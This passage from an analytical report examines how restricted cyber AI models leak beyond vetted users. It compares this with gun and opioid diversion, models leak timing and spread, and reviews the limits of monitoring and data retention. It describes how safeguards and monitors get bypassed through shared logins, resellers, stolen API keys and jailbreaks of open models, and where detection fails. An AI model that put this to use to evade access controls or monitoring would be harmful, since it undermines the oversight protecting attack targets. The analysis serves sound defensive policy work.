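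A fairer comparison leaves out everyone who got the drug from a doctor or other healthcare provider. Friends and relatives supplied about 75% of the remaining people in 2024, compared with about 88% in SAMHSA's figures for 2013–14. The definitions still don't match exactly, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but friends and relatives were the main suppliers in both periods, and most of them charged nothing.

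It would be useful to know how many of those friends had their own prescription, since a friend who bought the tablets from a dealer isn't a lawful holder. *Friends and relatives as sources of prescription opioids for misuse* (2019) examines how friends and relatives of young adults got the opioids they gave away, and notes "surprisingly little research" on the sources of misused opioids in general.

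The survey also misses some of the people most likely to buy from a dealer. SAMHSA doesn't offer it to people who live outside or in their cars, or who are in jail or prison, according to Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact*. The true share for dealers is therefore probably higher than 7.6%.

### Half a percent, ten percent or three quarters

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits how much of each controlled drug manufacturers may produce, and for five opioids it must first estimate how much people divert. Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly* reports that the DEA's estimated unit rates for 2026 are 0.53% for hydrocodone and 0.69% for oxycodone.

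SAMHSA found that 9.8% of the people who used hydrocodone in 2024 misused it at least once that year. That is almost twenty times the DEA's figure, but both could be right, because SAMHSA counts a person who took one extra tablet, while the DEA looks at the share of the supply that was diverted. Both figures differ from the finding that 75% of people outside the medical system relied on friends and relatives, which is close to a supply share.

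The DEA's figure may also be too low, because its method of detecting diversion would miss some cases. US states record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense in databases called prescription drug monitoring programs. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) lists three warning signs from this data: over-prescribing, "doctor shopping" (getting the same drug from several doctors) and payment in cash. None of these would reveal a patient with an ordinary prescription who gives leftover tablets to a relative.

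The same warning signs can also flag honest patients. Commenters on the DEA's proposal objected that patients change doctors when one retires, see several specialists, or pay cash because they have lost their insurance. The DEA replied that, in its experience, few legitimate prescriptions would match the warning signs and they would hardly affect the estimate. It may be right, but it gave no count. So the estimate probably includes some legitimate prescriptions and misses a common form of sharing, and it is less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

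Fink and colleagues (2018) reviewed 17 studies of whether the monitoring programs affected overdoses and found the evidence largely insufficient either way. Ten studies provided weak evidence that fatal overdoses fell, but three of the six that looked at heroin found that heroin overdoses rose, possibly because some people switched drugs. Overdoses are also only an indirect measure of diversion, since a program could stop a lot of sharing without preventing a death, or prevent deaths without stopping much sharing.

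### Patients who give medicine away

Surveys of patients come closest to a holder rate. Wilens and colleagues (2008) reviewed 21 studies of stimulants such as Ritalin, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They reported lifetime diversion rates of 16% to 29% among students with a prescription. But their summary describes these as students who had been asked to give, sell or trade their medicine, and some may have refused.

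Even if every one of them agreed, a person counted in the 29% lifetime rate may have shared only a single tablet before an exam. A lifetime rate also grows as people get older, so it is a poor guide to how many holders share in a given month. Students are also an unusual group because they live close to many people their own age who want the drug at the same time of year.

For opioids, the supply of spare tablets helps explain why sharing is so common. Bicket and colleagues (2017) reviewed six studies with 810 surgical patients and found that 67% to 92% of patients, depending on the study, had opioids left over. Most of these patients may never have given any away, but someone with tablets they no longer need can help a friend without a criminal motive or any loss to themselves.

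A vetted AI user is in a similar position if the organisation pays a flat fee or the user rarely reaches the usage limit, because lending a colleague the login for an afternoon takes away nothing the user would miss. Unpaid favours are therefore a plausible source of leaks from AI tiers, though the painkiller surveys can't show how common such favours are.

### Asking thousands of firms for an anonymous company

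In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran an unusually direct test of financial checks by asking firms for shell companies under false names. A shell company has no real business of its own, and one that nobody can trace to its owner is useful for hiding bribes or the proceeds of crime. International standards require the firms that set up companies for customers to find out who those customers are, and the study tested whether they do.

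The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 fictitious customers, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some customers had obvious warning signs in their profiles that suggested a corrupt official or a link to terrorism, while others seemed to be ordinary business customers. The researchers compared the replies to see whether firms treated suspicious customers more carefully.

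In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it didn't ask for any identity document at all. These percentages exclude the many firms that never answered. A firm that offered a company by email might also have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

Unanswered emails also make the results harder to interpret. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms were less likely to answer customers who seemed to pose a corruption risk, but also less likely to follow the identification rules with them. One explanation is that the careful firms ignored the email, leaving the careless ones to reply. If so, firms turned away more of these customers than the replies suggest, but the customers could still find a firm to serve them.

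Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied with identity-check rules significantly less than firms in developing countries, so strict formal rules and a well-funded government evidently didn't ensure that a firm asked for a passport. Offering to pay extra made firms less likely to comply, and mentioning international law had no significant effect.

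A criminal also needs only one careless firm. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of not mentioning documents, a customer who received ten replies would have a 92% chance of getting at least one that didn't mention them. The same calculation applies to repeated attempts with a forged passport, except that here the customer goes to a different firm each time, so no firm sees the earlier attempts.

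The percentages come from the first round of the experiment, in 2011 and 2012. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) report that the researchers repeated it in 2020 and 2021, and compare the two rounds with changes in countries' rules. The 48% measures how often a checker failed to ask in the first round, so it shouldn't be read as today's rate or as a diversion rate. That failure is closer to the forged-identity problem than to a lawful holder passing something on.

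### Rented accounts and the money that gets through

Money mules more closely resemble vetted users who lend out their access. They let criminals move money through their bank accounts, usually for a fee and sometimes without understanding what the transfers are for. The bank has checked the account holder's passport, but someone else is using the account. Criminals can also buy a ready-made account, as Resistant AI's researchers did.

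Police operations show that money muling happens on a large scale. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced in December 2023 that one coordinated operation had identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and led to 1,013 arrests. These figures can't show what share of account holders are mules, because they depend on how hard the police looked and which banks helped. As a percentage of European bank accounts, the mules identified would be a tiny number, mainly because almost everyone has an account and the police found only some of the mules.

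The most pessimistic figure in this field comes from a 2011 estimate by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. It estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. People sometimes cite this as proof that identity checks in banking fail 99.8% of the time.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 0.2% measures only how much money governments recovered. It leaves out the criminals banks turned away and the crimes people didn't attempt because they had no safe way to move the money. The estimate is also old, and it is rough because nobody can directly observe the total amount of laundered money. It does show that governments took back very little of what got through, even though banks keep records of payments and can freeze accounts.

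### How AI access differs

Several physical and technical differences determine how far one leak can spread and who can see it.

| What the holder passes on | Does the holder lose it? | How many people can it serve? | Can the company that supplied it see each use? | Can that company stop further use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Yes | One at a time | No | No |
| Tablets | Yes | A few, until they run out | No | No |
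| Bank account | No | Several, within the bank's limits | Yes | Yes |
| AI login or API key | No | Many, within usage limits | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes |
| AI output | No | Any number | No | No |

Someone who gives away a gun no longer has it, and someone who gives away tablets may run short, which limits how much they can give away. A patient who keeps running out early may also attract a doctor's attention. But a vetted AI user can share a login and keep using it, and can send the same exploit to a hundred people as easily as to one.

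A low rate of holders sharing access is therefore less reassuring for AI than it would be for medicine. If ten of a tier's 1,000 vetted holders (1%) share access and each helps one friend, ten outsiders benefit. If one of the ten instead serves a dozen customers, as the reseller in Anthropic's orthopoxvirus case did with an ordinary account, the total rises to 21, and that holder accounts for more than half of it. The rate would still be 1% if another of the ten posted a working exploit online, but the number of outsiders who benefit would have no obvious limit.

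An AI company can monitor and control the use of its product more easily than a gun manufacturer can. A gun manufacturer doesn't learn when someone fires its product, and ATF usually starts a trace only after the police have recovered the weapon. An AI company can record every request made with a shared login and disable the login remotely, though it can't recall outputs it has already delivered.

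Bank accounts are the closest comparison for AI logins because banks, like AI companies, see every use of an account and can freeze it. Money mules persist anyway, which suggests that these powers alone don't prevent account sharing. A payment between two individuals can be rent or the proceeds of fraud, and a bank's records, like an AI company's, show the activity more clearly than its purpose.

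There are also far fewer places to apply for restricted AI models than for a shell company. In 2012, someone refused by one company-formation firm could try thousands of others. OpenAI and Anthropic run most of the cyber tiers described here and can reject an applicant centrally, which should make shopping around much harder. This advantage shrinks as more security vendors offer the models to their own customers, because each vendor then checks applicants itself, and its fees depend on approving them.

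Someone who builds a gun at home can avoid the dealer's check without needing a straw purchaser. Everytown, again citing ATF, reports that police submitted 92,702 privately made firearms for tracing between 2017 and 2023, about 4% of all the crime guns they recovered and traced. An attacker who finds a good enough downloadable model can similarly bypass a verified-access tier, and would not be counted in any measure of how much the tier leaks.

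### What carries over to AI tiers

The evidence on guns and medicines suggests that many outsiders will reach a restricted model through someone the company approved, without facing the check themselves. Most prisoners who had been armed didn't buy their guns from a licensed dealer, and most people who misused painkillers from outside the medical system got them from someone they knew. Known AI cases fit this pattern. The Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview relied on a contractor, and resellers of ordinary accounts use recruits.

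Firms will probably also apply the same rule with very different degrees of care. The shell-company experiment is good evidence for this, and is most relevant to the vendors and employers that decide who uses an exemption after the AI company has approved the organisation. It is less relevant to OpenAI's or Anthropic's own reviewers, who have more to lose from a scandal than a small company-formation firm does.

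Percentages from these fields can't be applied to AI tiers. That would mean assuming that a penetration tester with a contract and a career to protect behaves like a student with spare Ritalin or a gun owner in 2016. The counts needed to calculate a holder rate for AI tiers don't appear to be public, and the supply share is even harder to calculate because nobody knows how many people use a restricted model without permission.

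A unit rate may not make sense for a model. Tablets are much alike, so 0.5% of them is a meaningful quantity, but 0.5% of a tier's output could be a few thousand harmless web pages or a single exploit for a hospital's network. Counting tokens or requests would make the exploit look trivial.

An AI company could use the shell-company experiment's method, though not its results. Testers could apply under invented professional histories to measure wrongful approvals, or ask vetted firms to lend their access to measure willingness to share. The company could then publish how often each approach succeeded. Willingness to share is still not quite the same as the proportion of holders who actually share access, because most may never be asked.

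## How quickly does an exemption spread beyond its holders?

A tier can leak within days of opening even if very few of its holders would ever share or lose their access, because each holder adds another chance of a leak. The first leak may reach only one person. The harm depends on how fast other unauthorized people gain access, and on how long it takes before anyone can download a model with the same capabilities.

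### The wait for the first outsider

David Lindner's argument in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, that every person admitted makes a leak more likely, has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that *N* people hold an exemption and each leaks it at an average rate of *r* times a year, at random moments and regardless of what the others do. The chance that one particular holder has not leaked by time *t* is e^(−*rt*). For *N* independent holders, the chance that nobody has leaked is the product of *N* such terms, or e^(−*Nrt*). The average wait for the first leak is the area under that curve:

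1 / (*N* × *r*) years

If each of 4,000 holders leaks at a rate of 1% a year, the tier has 40 leaks a year on average, and the expected wait for the first is about nine days.

| Holders | Leaks per holder per year | Expected wait for the first leak | Chance of a leak within five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 9 days | Over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 3 months | 81% |
| 400 | 0.1% | 2.5 years | 15% |
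| 25 | 1% | 4 years | 10% |

These rates are invented because nobody has published real ones, and 4,000 is a guess at what Lindner meant by "thousands". The last column uses five months because restricted cyber models have recently stayed ahead of downloadable ones for about that long.

The bottom row matches the 25 users that Anthropic allows each organisation in its Specialized Access tier. A hundred such organisations would have 2,500 users, and the expected wait would fall from four years to 15 days. A cap on users per organisation therefore protects a tier only if the company also limits the number of organisations.

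The formula still works when holders leak at different rates, as long as *r* is their average rate. A few careless people can raise that average a lot. If all 4,000 holders leak at 0.1% a year, the expected wait is three months, but if ten of them leak at 50%, it drops to about six weeks. Removing those ten would lengthen the wait more than removing half of the other holders.

Assuming that leaks are independent is a more serious problem, because colleagues often share systems. Suppose the 4,000 holders work at 40 organisations of equal size, each of which keeps all its keys on one server, and each server has a 1% chance of leaking per year. The expected wait for the first leak is then two and a half years instead of nine days, but that leak exposes a hundred people's access at once. The average number of keys exposed per year is the same in both cases.

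The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, but the risk is probably highest at launch, when the most people are curious. The same-day access to Mythos Preview suggests this.

### From one outsider to many

A branching model, which epidemiologists also use for infections, roughly describes how access then spreads. If each unauthorised user brings in *R* others on average, one outsider leads to *R* new users in the first round, *R*² in the second and *R*^*k* in round *k*.

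| *R* | Average total after ten rounds, including the first outsider | Average total in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 171 | No limit |
| 2 | 2,047 | No limit |

If *R* is below 1, the leak dies out, and the average total approaches 1 / (1 − *R*). If *R* is above 1, the leak grows until something outside the mathematical model stops it, such as a lack of interested people, the account's usage limit or the AI company.

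A round has no fixed length. If *R* is 2 and a round takes a week, about 2,000 people have access after ten weeks. If a round takes a month, 63 people have access after five months.

Leaks with the same average spread can also turn out very differently by chance. If nine outsiders in ten tell nobody and the tenth is a reseller who brings in 15 customers, *R* is 1.5, yet about 94% of leaks would still die out, most of them immediately, and the rest would grow very large. This pattern is probably more realistic than one in which everybody tells one or two friends. A string of small, harmless leaks would therefore be little evidence of how bad the next one could be.

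Fear of detection lowers *R*. Each new user adds traffic that the AI company might notice and is one more person who might talk, so someone with rare access has a good reason to share it with few people. The published accounts of the Mythos incident describe only a handful of users after two weeks, so the people the contractor let in apparently brought in few others.

Price can slow the spread of an exemption or speed it up. A high price keeps most buyers away, and someone who has paid it is unlikely to give the access away for free. But profit also gives the seller a reason to look for customers, though probably only a few discreet ones if a ban would mean losing a vetted account.

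Credentials lose all secrecy when criminals give them away. Okta studied logins released in a Telegram channel, where everyone could copy the same session token, so outsiders did not have to recruit one another. With that many people able to use the token, the theft would probably also become obvious sooner.

An intruder can gain further access without help, too. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study that put a decoy AI server on the internet, found that attackers who reached it also tried to extract cloud tokens and login keys, which a real server might have held.

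Outputs spread differently from accounts. Passing on an exploit adds no traffic for the AI company to notice, so the holder has one less reason to hold back. But a criminal who plans to use the exploit has a reason to keep it private, because wider use would bring a patch sooner.

No one seems to have measured *R* for any restricted AI tier. The model is useful mainly because it separates two problems that need different remedies. Careless holders make the first leak happen sooner, and resellers make it bigger.

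### How soon thieves use an exposed key

Experiments with planted keys measure one part of this process well, the time between a key's theft and the first attempt to use it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the pseudonymous security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoy servers with files that seemed to contain Amazon cloud credentials. The credentials gave no access but raised an alarm when anyone tried them. On 29 August 2026 a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and tried them on Amazon's AI service ten seconds later. A machine in Brussels took another decoy on 3 September and also tried it after ten seconds.

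Both machines requested Amazon's cheapest text model, so the thief was probably testing whether the keys worked before using or selling them. The thief's software also searched for OpenAI and Anthropic credentials, as some infostealers do.

The ten seconds run from theft to first use and don't include the time the thief took to find the file. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment that measured the whole interval, from a key's exposure to its first attempted use. Researchers at Entro, a company that sells protection for such keys, posted working Amazon keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. Cabra doesn't report how many keys the researchers posted, and the experiment seems to date from around early 2025, so the average is only a rough guide.

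Some of the thieves in Entro's experiment first checked which AI models the account could use, so a thief with a vetted holder's cloud key might learn within minutes that the key gave access to a restricted model.

Neither experiment measures *r*, because the researchers deliberately left the keys where thieves look. But the experiments do show that once a holder publishes a key by mistake, the remaining delay is trivial compared with a wait of nine days or three months. How soon a tier leaks this way therefore depends almost entirely on how often holders make that mistake.

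Thieves and resellers also adopt new models quickly. Morin reports that attackers began trying to reach DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release, and MiniMax redirected much of its Claude traffic to a new model within 24 hours. Both models were public, so neither case shows how fast anyone could get past a restriction.

### When everyone can have the capability anyway

A leak matters most while outsiders have no other way to get the same help. That period usually ends when a developer releases an open-weight model that can provide it. Anyone can download such a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Users can then remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor or ban them.

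The best-documented estimate for cyber skills is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Zhipu released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results put the open-weight lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

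CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. In October, Lee and Barry estimated that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6-7 months behind on cyber (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

Estimates of the gap in general ability tend to be shorter. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days before that date. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. It grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made on release day makes open models look closer than they usually are.

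The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones, in which case the private benchmarks give the better estimate.

For a verified-access tier, the lag should start when the first vetted holders get a model, which may be before its public release. Raschka counts from public releases and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Two recent cases allow a more direct count.

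Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that compared results on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, called it a major advance in exploit development. AISI warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would soon make the same advance. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

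*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had concluded by the end of September that models similar to Mythos Preview were available to attackers, a lag of four to six months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and Lee and Barry's estimate may imply that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind Mythos Preview. But later evidence also points to a lag of several months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that on three new simulated networks, the Chinese model, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's restricted model from about five months earlier, in June.

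Public closed models can catch up sooner than open-weight ones. NIST (2026) reported in the summer that four public closed models had completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks, the best of them in seven of ten attempts, while the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten. This lead matters less for a leak, because public closed models still refuse many requests for help with such attacks, while open-weight models are both capable and compliant. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

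The capability is also inexpensive. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release. Someone who wanted that kind of help in October therefore had little reason to steal a vetted account.

Five months is still a long time for thousands of people to keep a secret. For 4,000 holders to have an even chance of going that long without a leak, *r* would have to be about 0.04% a year, or one leak a year for every 2,400 holders. A more modest aim is to delay the first leak and keep it small. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during its head start, and one outsider building websites in April would not have undone that work.

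An exploit that a thief copies soon becomes easier to get elsewhere, as downloadable models reach the same level of skill. But a thief who keeps control of a vetted account may receive each new restricted model when the real holder does, and so stay several months ahead of everyone who relies on downloads.

These estimates cover cyber skills and general ability, and AISI cautions against applying its figures to other subjects. The lag for help with dangerous biology could be quite different.

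### The leaks nobody hears about

The public record probably makes leaks look faster and rarer than they are, because it includes those that somebody discovered or boasted about, such as the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview, but misses those that careful people kept quiet.

*The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) cites 2022 estimates that organisations took six to eight months on average to detect a data breach. That average covers ordinary breaches and excludes any that were never found. If leaks from AI tiers take as long to notice, many will be discovered only after open-weight models have caught up.

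A young programme makes the known leaks look especially quick. Project Glasswing is eight months old, so any leak from it that the public knows about must have happened and come to light in less time than that. Slower ones can't be in the record yet. (ATF's time-to-crime figures have a related flaw, since they include only guns that the police recover.)

Even people who set out to watch for theft miss some of it. hrbrmstr's decoy servers never logged the Brussels machine, and the theft came to light only because the stolen credential had a built-in alarm, which most real credentials lack.

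Known cases therefore give something closer to a minimum for *r* than an estimate. Suppose, generously, that the contractor in the Mythos case was one of 4,000 holders and that this was the only leak in eight months. The rate would then be about 0.04% a year, and leaks would occur eight months apart on average. If only one leak in ten becomes public, the rate is nearer 0.4%, and leaks occur every 24 days on average.

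## What can monitoring detect?

An AI company looks for leaks mainly by searching its own records. These include login times and locations, payment methods and, if the company keeps them, the requests and the model's answers. Each way a verified-access tier can fail leaves different traces in these records, but most also have innocent explanations.

| What went wrong | Evidence the AI company may have | Innocent explanation |
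|---|---|---|
| False identity | A device, payment method or network that banned accounts also used | An office or VPN that many unrelated people share |
| Stolen credential | A new location or device, or a sudden change in the work | A business trip, a new laptop or a new client |
| Shared login | Sessions that overlap but come from different places | One engineer running software on several machines |
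| Pool of accounts behind a reseller | Many accounts with the same payment details, timing or prompts | One large company's automated software |
| Disloyal insider | Little except the content of the requests | A job the employer authorised |
| Output passed on by hand | None | None needed |

An impostor who passes the identity check starts with a clean account, so the evidence usually comes from a connection to something the company has already banned. In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to relay servers that a banned group of accounts had also used. A front who had no history with banned accounts and worked from their own laptop would show no such connection.

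A thief's location or device can reveal the theft, but some known thefts went on for weeks. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, who used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only stolen keys, and the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic doesn't say whether it or the owners noticed first. Both campaigns attacked strangers' networks, which should look suspicious from most accounts, but less so from a penetration-testing firm's.

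A disloyal insider works from the expected place on the expected device, so the company has little to monitor except the content of the insider's conversations with the model. Content can reveal a lot when people are careless. Iranian state propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation, in which people asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their own security precautions. But a tester who wants an exploit for private use has no reason to tell the model what it is for.

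An account's records don't show what happens to an output after the account holder passes it on by hand. The AI company would have to find out from an outside source, for instance if someone published an exploit that carried a watermark or matched a saved conversation.

### How investigators link accounts

Pools of accounts leave the most evidence, because accounts doing the same work tend to resemble one another. In February 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

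Monitoring can link accounts to one another and, as a separate task, help identify who runs them. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was dividing the same work among them. It then traced the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek using request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms and confirmed the identification.

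Anthropic has high confidence in these findings but hasn't published the metadata, so outsiders can't check them. A match with a named researcher is probably strong evidence. Shared infrastructure is weaker evidence. Two Chinese surveillance operations in the September report used the same commercial VPN exit, but such an exit can serve many unrelated customers. Similarly, a link between two accounts may identify only a reseller that rivals share, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did.

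These methods are much less useful against a small leak from a verified-access tier. If a vetted user lets three friends use their account, investigators have no second account to compare it with.

### How the published cases came to light

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Of the nine influence operations in its September report, Anthropic says it began investigating seven through its own work and two after outside tips. One tip came from the investigative group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, and the other from OpenAI, which had seen a repeat offender on its own platform. The report doesn't mention a tip in any of its six weapons cases.

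OpenAI has also relied on information from outsiders. A tip from an industry partner led it to accounts that may have belonged to North Korean hackers, according to OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company connected several accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing the accounts' operator post evidence of the work on Telegram.

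Two in nine is a poor estimate of the share of misuse that outsiders find, because companies choose which cases to publish and publish only a small selection. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Influence operations also end in public posts, which journalists can find, whereas outsiders may be unable to detect a private exploit until someone uses it.

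The best-known leak of a restricted model apparently came to light because a member of the Discord group that used Mythos Preview showed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic's monitoring did reveal a different attempt to reach a restricted model. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its API keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the attacker tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. But Anthropic could follow the attack largely because the attacker was using Claude, and it would have seen much less if the attacker had used a downloaded model.

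### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Suppose a company has 10,000 vetted accounts and 100 of them are compromised. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 would flag 90 compromised accounts and 198 honest ones. Only 31% of the 288 flagged accounts would be compromised, even though the detector's error rates sound low.

| Compromised accounts in 10,000 | Share of them caught | Share of honest accounts flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are compromised |
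|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 2% | 288 | 31% |
| 100 | 100% | 2% | 298 | 34% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.2% | 110 | 82% |
| 10 | 90% | 2% | 209 | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.2% | 29 | 31% |

Catching every compromised account barely improves the share of flags that are correct, because honest accounts cause most of the flags. Reducing false flags tenfold helps far more. The number of compromised accounts matters just as much. If only 10 accounts in 10,000 are compromised, 96% of the accounts the original detector flags are honest.

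A list that is 31% right can still be useful. One person who spent an hour on each account could review all 288 in about seven working weeks. But a company that automatically banned everyone on the list would cut off 198 honest customers.

The example also assumes that the company runs the detector once. If the detector ran every week and its false flags fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 65% of honest holders at least once a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same unusual accounts repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but some would face constant suspicion.

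Investigators can narrow the list by looking for a second sign. If half of the compromised accounts and 5% of the honest ones show a login from a new device, about 55 of the 288 flagged accounts would show both signs, and 82% of those would be compromised. However, the company would set aside the other 45 compromised accounts it had flagged. The calculation assumes that the two signs are unrelated among honest customers, but a tester who starts a contract abroad with a client's laptop may trigger both.

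In tiers for vetted security work, monitoring loses one of the most useful signs of a compromised account. Suppose half of all compromised accounts ask for a working exploit. If only one honest customer in 100 does so, the request is strong evidence that the account is compromised. In a tier for penetration testers, half of the honest customers might ask for one too, so the request would not help distinguish compromised accounts from honest ones. The target owner's consent to the test makes the request lawful, but the AI company usually can't see that consent.

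The same problem arose in practice with the Russian-speaking malware developer, who mostly asked ChatGPT for pieces of code that OpenAI judged "not inherently malicious" on their own. Anthropic similarly concludes that a classifier (software that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden ones) can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical biology work. It says safe access also requires information about the account and institution, and some data retention.

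A company that runs a verified-access tier knows what work each user described when applying and which organisation vouched for them, so it could notice if a hospital's security team suddenly started studying industrial control systems. This would work less well for a security-testing firm, whose clients may change every month.

### What the company can't see

Many business customers don't want an AI company to keep their data, and some can't allow it. When customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law or safety requires it. Approved customers can have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the models' answers. Automated systems still check each request as it arrives, but they can't compare it with what the same customer sent a week earlier.

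That comparison matters most for catching careful attackers, who can divide a job into ordinary-looking parts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites this tactic as a reason to store data for a meaningful period, and adds that stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models. It acknowledged in August that the requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

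One of Anthropic's biology cases supports the argument for retention. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and that used a zero-retention service to hide their conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. Some monitoring is still possible under zero retention, since the classifier caught the original request without stored history.

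A thirty-day retention period may also be too short. If an organisation discovers a disloyal insider after six months, the AI company will probably have deleted the relevant conversations, unless an earlier investigation preserved them.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the 30-day retention rule to Fable and Mythos models wherever customers use them, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. As of November, some customers could temporarily use Fable models with zero retention, but the exception didn't mention Mythos. Even under the same retention rule, the AI company can have less evidence when customers use its models through a cloud. The cloud company normally handles login and payment, so the AI company's investigators may have to ask it for details that would otherwise be in their own records. OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Amazon's cloud but still approves each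 customer itself.

People who use models from several companies are also harder to track. The chikungunya platform's developer used other companies' models for biology requests that Claude was likely to refuse, so no single company could see all of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, which is a good reason for companies to share what they find.

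Privacy rules also limit who may investigate a flag. Anthropic's business customers told it that only their own trained staff could review some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. An AI company that insisted on reading everything would therefore lose some of the banks and hospitals its tiers are meant to protect.

Independent researchers have less privacy than these organisations. Zero data retention never applied to personal ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI may therefore see more of an individual Daybreak Blue holder's activity than of a bank's.

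### Private Safety Processing for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's answer to the retention problem is Private Safety Processing, which it announced in August 2026. Customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber, its most tightly restricted cyber model, in a project with zero retention must set it up, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how the system works:

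1. The customer stores its prompts and the model's answers on infrastructure it controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together, looking for patterns that a check of each request would miss.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI's staff receive only the type of alert and its severity, while the customer receives the full alert.
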